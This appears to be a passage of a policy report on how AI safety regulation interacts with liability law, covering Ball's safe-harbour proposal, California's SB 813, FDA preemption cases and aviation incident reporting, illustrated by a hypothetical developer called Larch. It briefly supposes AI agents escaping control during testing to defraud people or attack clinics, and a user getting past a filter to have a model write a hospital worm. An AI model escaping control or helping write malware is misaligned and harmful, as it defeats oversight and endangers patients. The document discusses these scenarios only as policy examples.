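Governments can combine consultation and liability, but each tends to weaken the other. A developer that fears lawsuits may tell officials less, and one that can use official approval as a defence has less reason to fear lawsuits. Keeping safety reports out of court, while letting victims obtain the underlying facts, probably weakens both least. Aviation regulators have received many more reports after promising not to punish or expose the people who made them, though it is hard to tell how many accidents this prevented. California considered shielding certified developers from lawsuits, but the law it passed in September 2026 does not.

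### What candour can cost

Suppose a Larch engineer writes to the regulator that the filter isn't ready. If the clinics later sue in an American court, they can demand Larch's correspondence with the regulator, and a jury could read the engineer's warning.

Sharing legal advice with a regulator is riskier still. Communications between a company and its lawyers are normally private, but most federal appeals courts that have considered the question say a company can't show such a document to a government agency and then withhold it from private plaintiffs. Congress made an exception for banks, which can give these documents to their supervisors and still withhold them from plaintiffs. An AI regulator would need a similar law to have equally open conversations with developers.

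California's complaint against OpenAI relies partly on the company's own admissions about losing control of its agents. A lawyer at another developer might conclude that it is safer to admit less.

Keeping reports from the public doesn't remove this risk. Under California's SB 53, developers' summaries of the risks from models they use internally are confidential once the state receives them. But a plaintiff can usually demand the developer's own copy.

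However, much of what Larch would tell a regulator is already in its test results, emails and logs, which the clinics could demand anyway. A report mainly adds a clear date by which managers knew of the problem, a readable summary and perhaps a frank opinion about the cause. So the fear of lawsuits may discourage Larch more from investigating a fault or writing down its conclusions than from sharing basic facts.

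### When approval becomes a defence

Two Supreme Court cases about medical products show how a regulator's approval can reduce liability. In 1996, during a heart procedure, Charles Riegel's doctor inflated a balloon catheter beyond the limit on its label, and it burst in Riegel's artery. Riegel and his wife sued the maker, Medtronic. The FDA had put the catheter through premarket approval, its most demanding review for devices, which takes its staff about 1,200 hours on average.

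A 1976 federal law bars states from imposing safety requirements on medical devices if those requirements differ from the FDA's or add to them. In Riegel v. Medtronic (2008), the Supreme Court ruled eight to one that most injury claims over devices approved through the FDA's full review amount to such requirements, so the Riegels lost their suit. Patients can still sue if the maker broke the FDA's rules. Most devices reach the market through a much quicker review, and the Court had already refused to give their makers the same protection.

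Drug makers didn't get this protection in Wyeth v. Levine (2009). Diana Levine lost part of her arm to gangrene after a nausea drug entered an artery. The FDA-approved label warned of this danger but didn't prohibit the injection method that caused her injury. A jury found the warning inadequate, and the Supreme Court upheld the verdict 6–3. Congress had passed no similar restriction on suits over drugs, and the company could have strengthened its warning without waiting for FDA permission. The majority also thought lawsuits helped reveal risks that the FDA lacked the resources to find.

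A drug maker can still defend itself by showing that the FDA would have rejected a stronger warning. The Supreme Court explained in 2019 that the company must have fully informed the FDA of the reasons for that warning. A defence based on approval can therefore encourage companies to be candid with the regulator, provided they lose the defence if they hide something.

The results differed mainly because the two laws are worded differently, but Wyeth is probably the better guide for frontier AI. The maker of an approved device generally needs the FDA's permission to change its design, so it would be harsh to hold the maker liable for leaving the design alone, but Larch can improve its filter at any time.

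### Three ways to combine them

Lawmakers can decide how much protection a developer gets for cooperating. Three designs cover most of the options.

- **Minimum standard.** The developer has to meet the regulator's standard, and victims can still sue it for any harm.
- **Safe harbour.** A developer that meets the standard is free from some or all liability.
- **Protected reports.** Victims can sue as usual, but they can't use what the developer told a safety regulator. They can still use the facts behind it.

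American law usually uses the minimum standard, and Shavell's model generally favours it. But under it, Larch gets no protection for being open, and it could follow all the officials' advice and still lose in court.

### Ball's safe harbour

Ball proposes that a government commission license private organisations to set safety standards and audit developers against them once a year. Joining would be voluntary. A developer that met the standards would be free from tort liability when somebody else misused its model, so the clinics couldn't sue Larch over ordinary carelessness in its filter.

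The protection wouldn't cover a developer that had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent, meaning much more careless than ordinary negligence requires. It also wouldn't cover harm from the developer's own use of a model, such as when an agent escapes during testing and defrauds people. States could still sue under consumer protection law. The private overseer could withdraw a developer's protection for breaking its standards, and the government could withdraw the overseer's licence, which would end the protection of every developer the overseer had certified.

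Ball compares AI to the telephone network and electricity. Someone who loses money to telephone fraud can't sue the phone company, and Ball thinks that without similar protection, a developer could face claims over almost anything people do with its model. He also worries that judges and juries without technical expertise would set the first safety standards, in whatever order cases reached them.

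The comparison with telephones is weak for a company like Larch. Larch's model would write the worm, whereas a phone company doesn't help callers write their scams. Larch also already screens requests. The clinics would be left with a claim against a criminal who probably couldn't pay. Congress set up a compensation fund when it shielded vaccine makers, but none of the seven terms in Ball's outline creates one.

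An early draft of California's SB 813 included a similar shield, and legislative staff raised other objections to it. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) warns that a certified developer would have little financial reason to keep looking for new dangers, and that competing certifiers would lower their standards to attract clients.

Ball's rule about withdrawing an overseer's licence is meant to prevent that. Developers would avoid a lax overseer because they could lose their own protection if another client caused a disaster. But with only five frontier developers, withdrawing one licence might expose two or three of them to lawsuits at once, so a government might hesitate to withdraw it.

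Ball suggests weaker versions of the safe harbour. It could cover only incidents below a limit, such as $500 million of property damage. Above the limit, courts could presume that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the victim showed otherwise, or the protection could end completely. Ending it there would preserve some deterrence against disasters, which fits Schwartzstein and Shleifer's argument against complete shields for very dangerous activities. But the safe harbour would still remove liability for many harms Larch could easily pay for, where the threat of a lawsuit works best.

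### How California dropped its shield

The March 2025 draft of SB 813 went further than Ball's proposal. Certification would have been a complete defence to claims for injury or property damage unless the misconduct was intentional, and it would have protected companies that used a certified model as well as the developer. The Senate Judiciary Committee gave the example of a taxi company that notices serious faults in its certified self-driving software but keeps its cars on the road, and one of them kills a pedestrian. Under the draft, the pedestrian's family couldn't have sued either the taxi company or the developer. Ball's proposal excludes self-driving cars and reckless conduct, so that example doesn't count against it.

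In April 2025 the bill's author, Senator Jerry McNerney, agreed to replace the defence with a presumption that a certified developer had taken due care. Victims could overcome it with contrary evidence. The bill stalled the following month. LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026) shows that McNerney amended the bill again in January 2026. The later versions summarised in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) do not include the presumption.

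Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 on 9 September 2026. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives developers no protection from lawsuits. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, the fact that an audit followed a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. A jury could hear about Larch's audit and still find Larch negligent.

That probably changes little, since courts already consider whether a company followed recognised standards. The law also doesn't keep audit findings secret in a lawsuit, so any criticism of Larch's filter in an audit could help the clinics.

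The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the state has another year to decide how it will choose the independent organisations that assess AI risks. No developer has to hire one. If Larch does, it can pay the organisation a market rate, but the payment can't depend on the result.

### Who wants protection from lawsuits?

The California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet, a technology trade group, opposed early drafts of the bill in 2025 even though the drafts offered almost complete immunity. Both groups thought the criteria were unclear and that industry would have too little say. So offering immunity may not be enough to get companies to accept standards they distrust.

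Developers have taken different positions. OpenAI supported the Illinois bill that would shield developers from some claims over disasters. Anthropic called in June 2026 for compulsory testing by independent evaluators, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026). A government that makes testing compulsory doesn't need to offer a shield to persuade developers to take part.

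The Consumer Attorneys of California, which represents plaintiffs' lawyers, argued that a company could already use compliance with good standards to show it had been careful, and that a shield would matter most when the standards were bad. The group opposed the bill in 2025 but was no longer a registered opponent in July 2026, after the shield had been removed.

Safety advocates were divided in 2025. A group of academics and civil society experts supported the bill because they thought independent specialists could keep standards up to date. Three other groups, including the Children's Advocacy Institute, asked legislators to remove the shield and require developers to accept regulation. By July 2026 the Alliance for Secure AI supported the bill, and Encode and the Secure AI Project supported it if it was amended. The shield had been removed by then, but the bill had also changed in other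 ways, so the removal may not explain all of this support.

The bill's sponsor, Fathom, hoped to become one of the certifiers, and Ball was a fellow there when he wrote his proposal. This is a reason to look closely at who would choose and supervise the certifiers, though it doesn't make the idea wrong.

### What aviation does with reports

In December 1974 the crew of a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport near Washington misunderstood their instructions, descended too early and hit a mountain. All 92 people on board died. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same instructions and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA's.

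The FAA set up a national reporting system in 1976 and had NASA run it, because pilots didn't trust an agency that could suspend their licences. NASA removes names before it shares a report. The FAA doesn't use these reports to punish pilots, unless they involve an accident or a crime. If the FAA learns of an accidental violation some other way, it generally waives the penalty for a pilot who filed a report within ten days.

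Protection in private lawsuits is less complete. Airlines also run reporting programmes with the FAA, and American courts have disagreed about whether crash victims can obtain those reports. A federal court in Florida gave the reports some protection in 1997, but one in Kentucky refused to in 2008.

The rules for accident investigations come closer to the protected-report design. Federal law keeps the National Transportation Safety Board's official report on a crash, including its view of the cause, out of suits for damages, but victims can still use the board's investigators' factual reports. Similarly, a 2005 law protects the reports that hospitals send to patient safety organisations but leaves the patient's medical record available to a court.

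Protecting people who report mistakes seems to produce more reports. After Denmark changed its law in 2001 to let air traffic controllers report mistakes confidentially and without punishment, reports rose from about 15 a year to more than 900 in the first year. But the law also made it an offence not to report, so the protection may not account for the whole increase.

It is harder to show that the extra reports prevented accidents. Flying has become much safer since 1976, but better aircraft, training and collision warnings also helped. Voluntary reports can't show how common a problem is, because nobody knows how many people stayed silent.

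Officials can also be too lenient with a company that reports its own violations. In 2007 Southwest Airlines told the FAA that it had missed compulsory checks for cracks on 46 planes. An FAA supervisor accepted the report under a programme that spares airlines from fines, and let Southwest keep flying planes it had not yet checked. The FAA proposed a $10.2 million fine only after two of its inspectors complained about the supervisor. An AI regulator would need to make protection depend on fixing the problem.

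Pilots also have a stronger reason to report than Larch does, because they could die in the next crash, while Larch's report might help a competitor or delay a profitable release.

### A near miss at Larch

Suppose that in March an AI developer called Larch discovers that a user got past its filter and had its model write a worm to attack a hospital. The hospital's own security stopped the worm. Larch reports the near miss, officials recommend a second layer of screening, and Larch adds it. In November another criminal gets past both layers with a similar method and shuts down clinics, which sue Larch for negligence.

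Under a minimum standard, the clinics can obtain the report. Larch can hardly claim that the attack was unforeseeable, but it can show that it followed the officials' advice. The jury can still decide that two layers weren't enough. If Larch had ignored the advice, the report would be among the clinics' best evidence and might support punitive damages.

Under Ball's safe harbour, a judge would probably dismiss the case, because a criminal misused a certified model. If Larch had ignored the officials, the clinics could argue that it was grossly negligent, but they would need the report to prove it, so Larch would still have some reason to avoid creating the report. If one of Larch's own agents had escaped and attacked the clinics, the safe harbour wouldn't apply.

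If the law protects reports, the clinics can't use Larch's, but they can demand the logs from March and question Larch's engineers under oath about what they knew. They can probably prove that Larch knew about the weakness. They can't use Larch's analysis of what went wrong, and they might not learn what officials advised, which would be a serious loss if Larch had ignored the advice. A legislature might therefore protect what the company volunteers but not the officials' recommendations.

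The design also affects whether Larch reports at all. In an example with invented figures, the near miss means a 5 per cent chance of a later attack that costs the clinics $200 million. The second layer costs $1 million and halves that chance, but Larch learns about it only by reporting. The clinics have a 30 per cent chance of winning without the report and 60 per cent with it. The table shows Larch's expected costs, assuming the safe harbour holds.

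| Design | Larch stays silent | Larch reports and adds screening |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum standard | $3 million | $4 million |
| Safe harbour | $0 | $1 million |
| Protected reports | $3 million | $2.5 million |

Reporting saves Larch money only if the law protects the report. Under the safe harbour, Larch would need another reason to report, such as an overseer making it a condition of certification. Yet the screening is worthwhile for the public, because it costs $1 million and reduces expected harm from $10 million to $5 million.

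The result depends heavily on how much the report helps the clinics. If the clinics could prove just as much from Larch's logs, reporting would cost Larch $2.5 million even with a minimum standard, and Larch would have a reason to report without any special protection. A penalty for silence could also lead Larch to report. In this example, Larch would report under any of the designs if it expected to pay more than $1 million for staying silent.

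California's current law, SB 53, is closest to a minimum standard, and it may not require Larch to report the near miss. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection notes that amendments to the bill made some kinds of incident reportable only if they cause actual harm. Even if Larch had to report an incident, the maximum penalty of $1 million per violation wouldn't be enough to make it do so in this example, because it might never get caught. If Larch reported the near miss voluntarily, the clinics could probably use the report against it.
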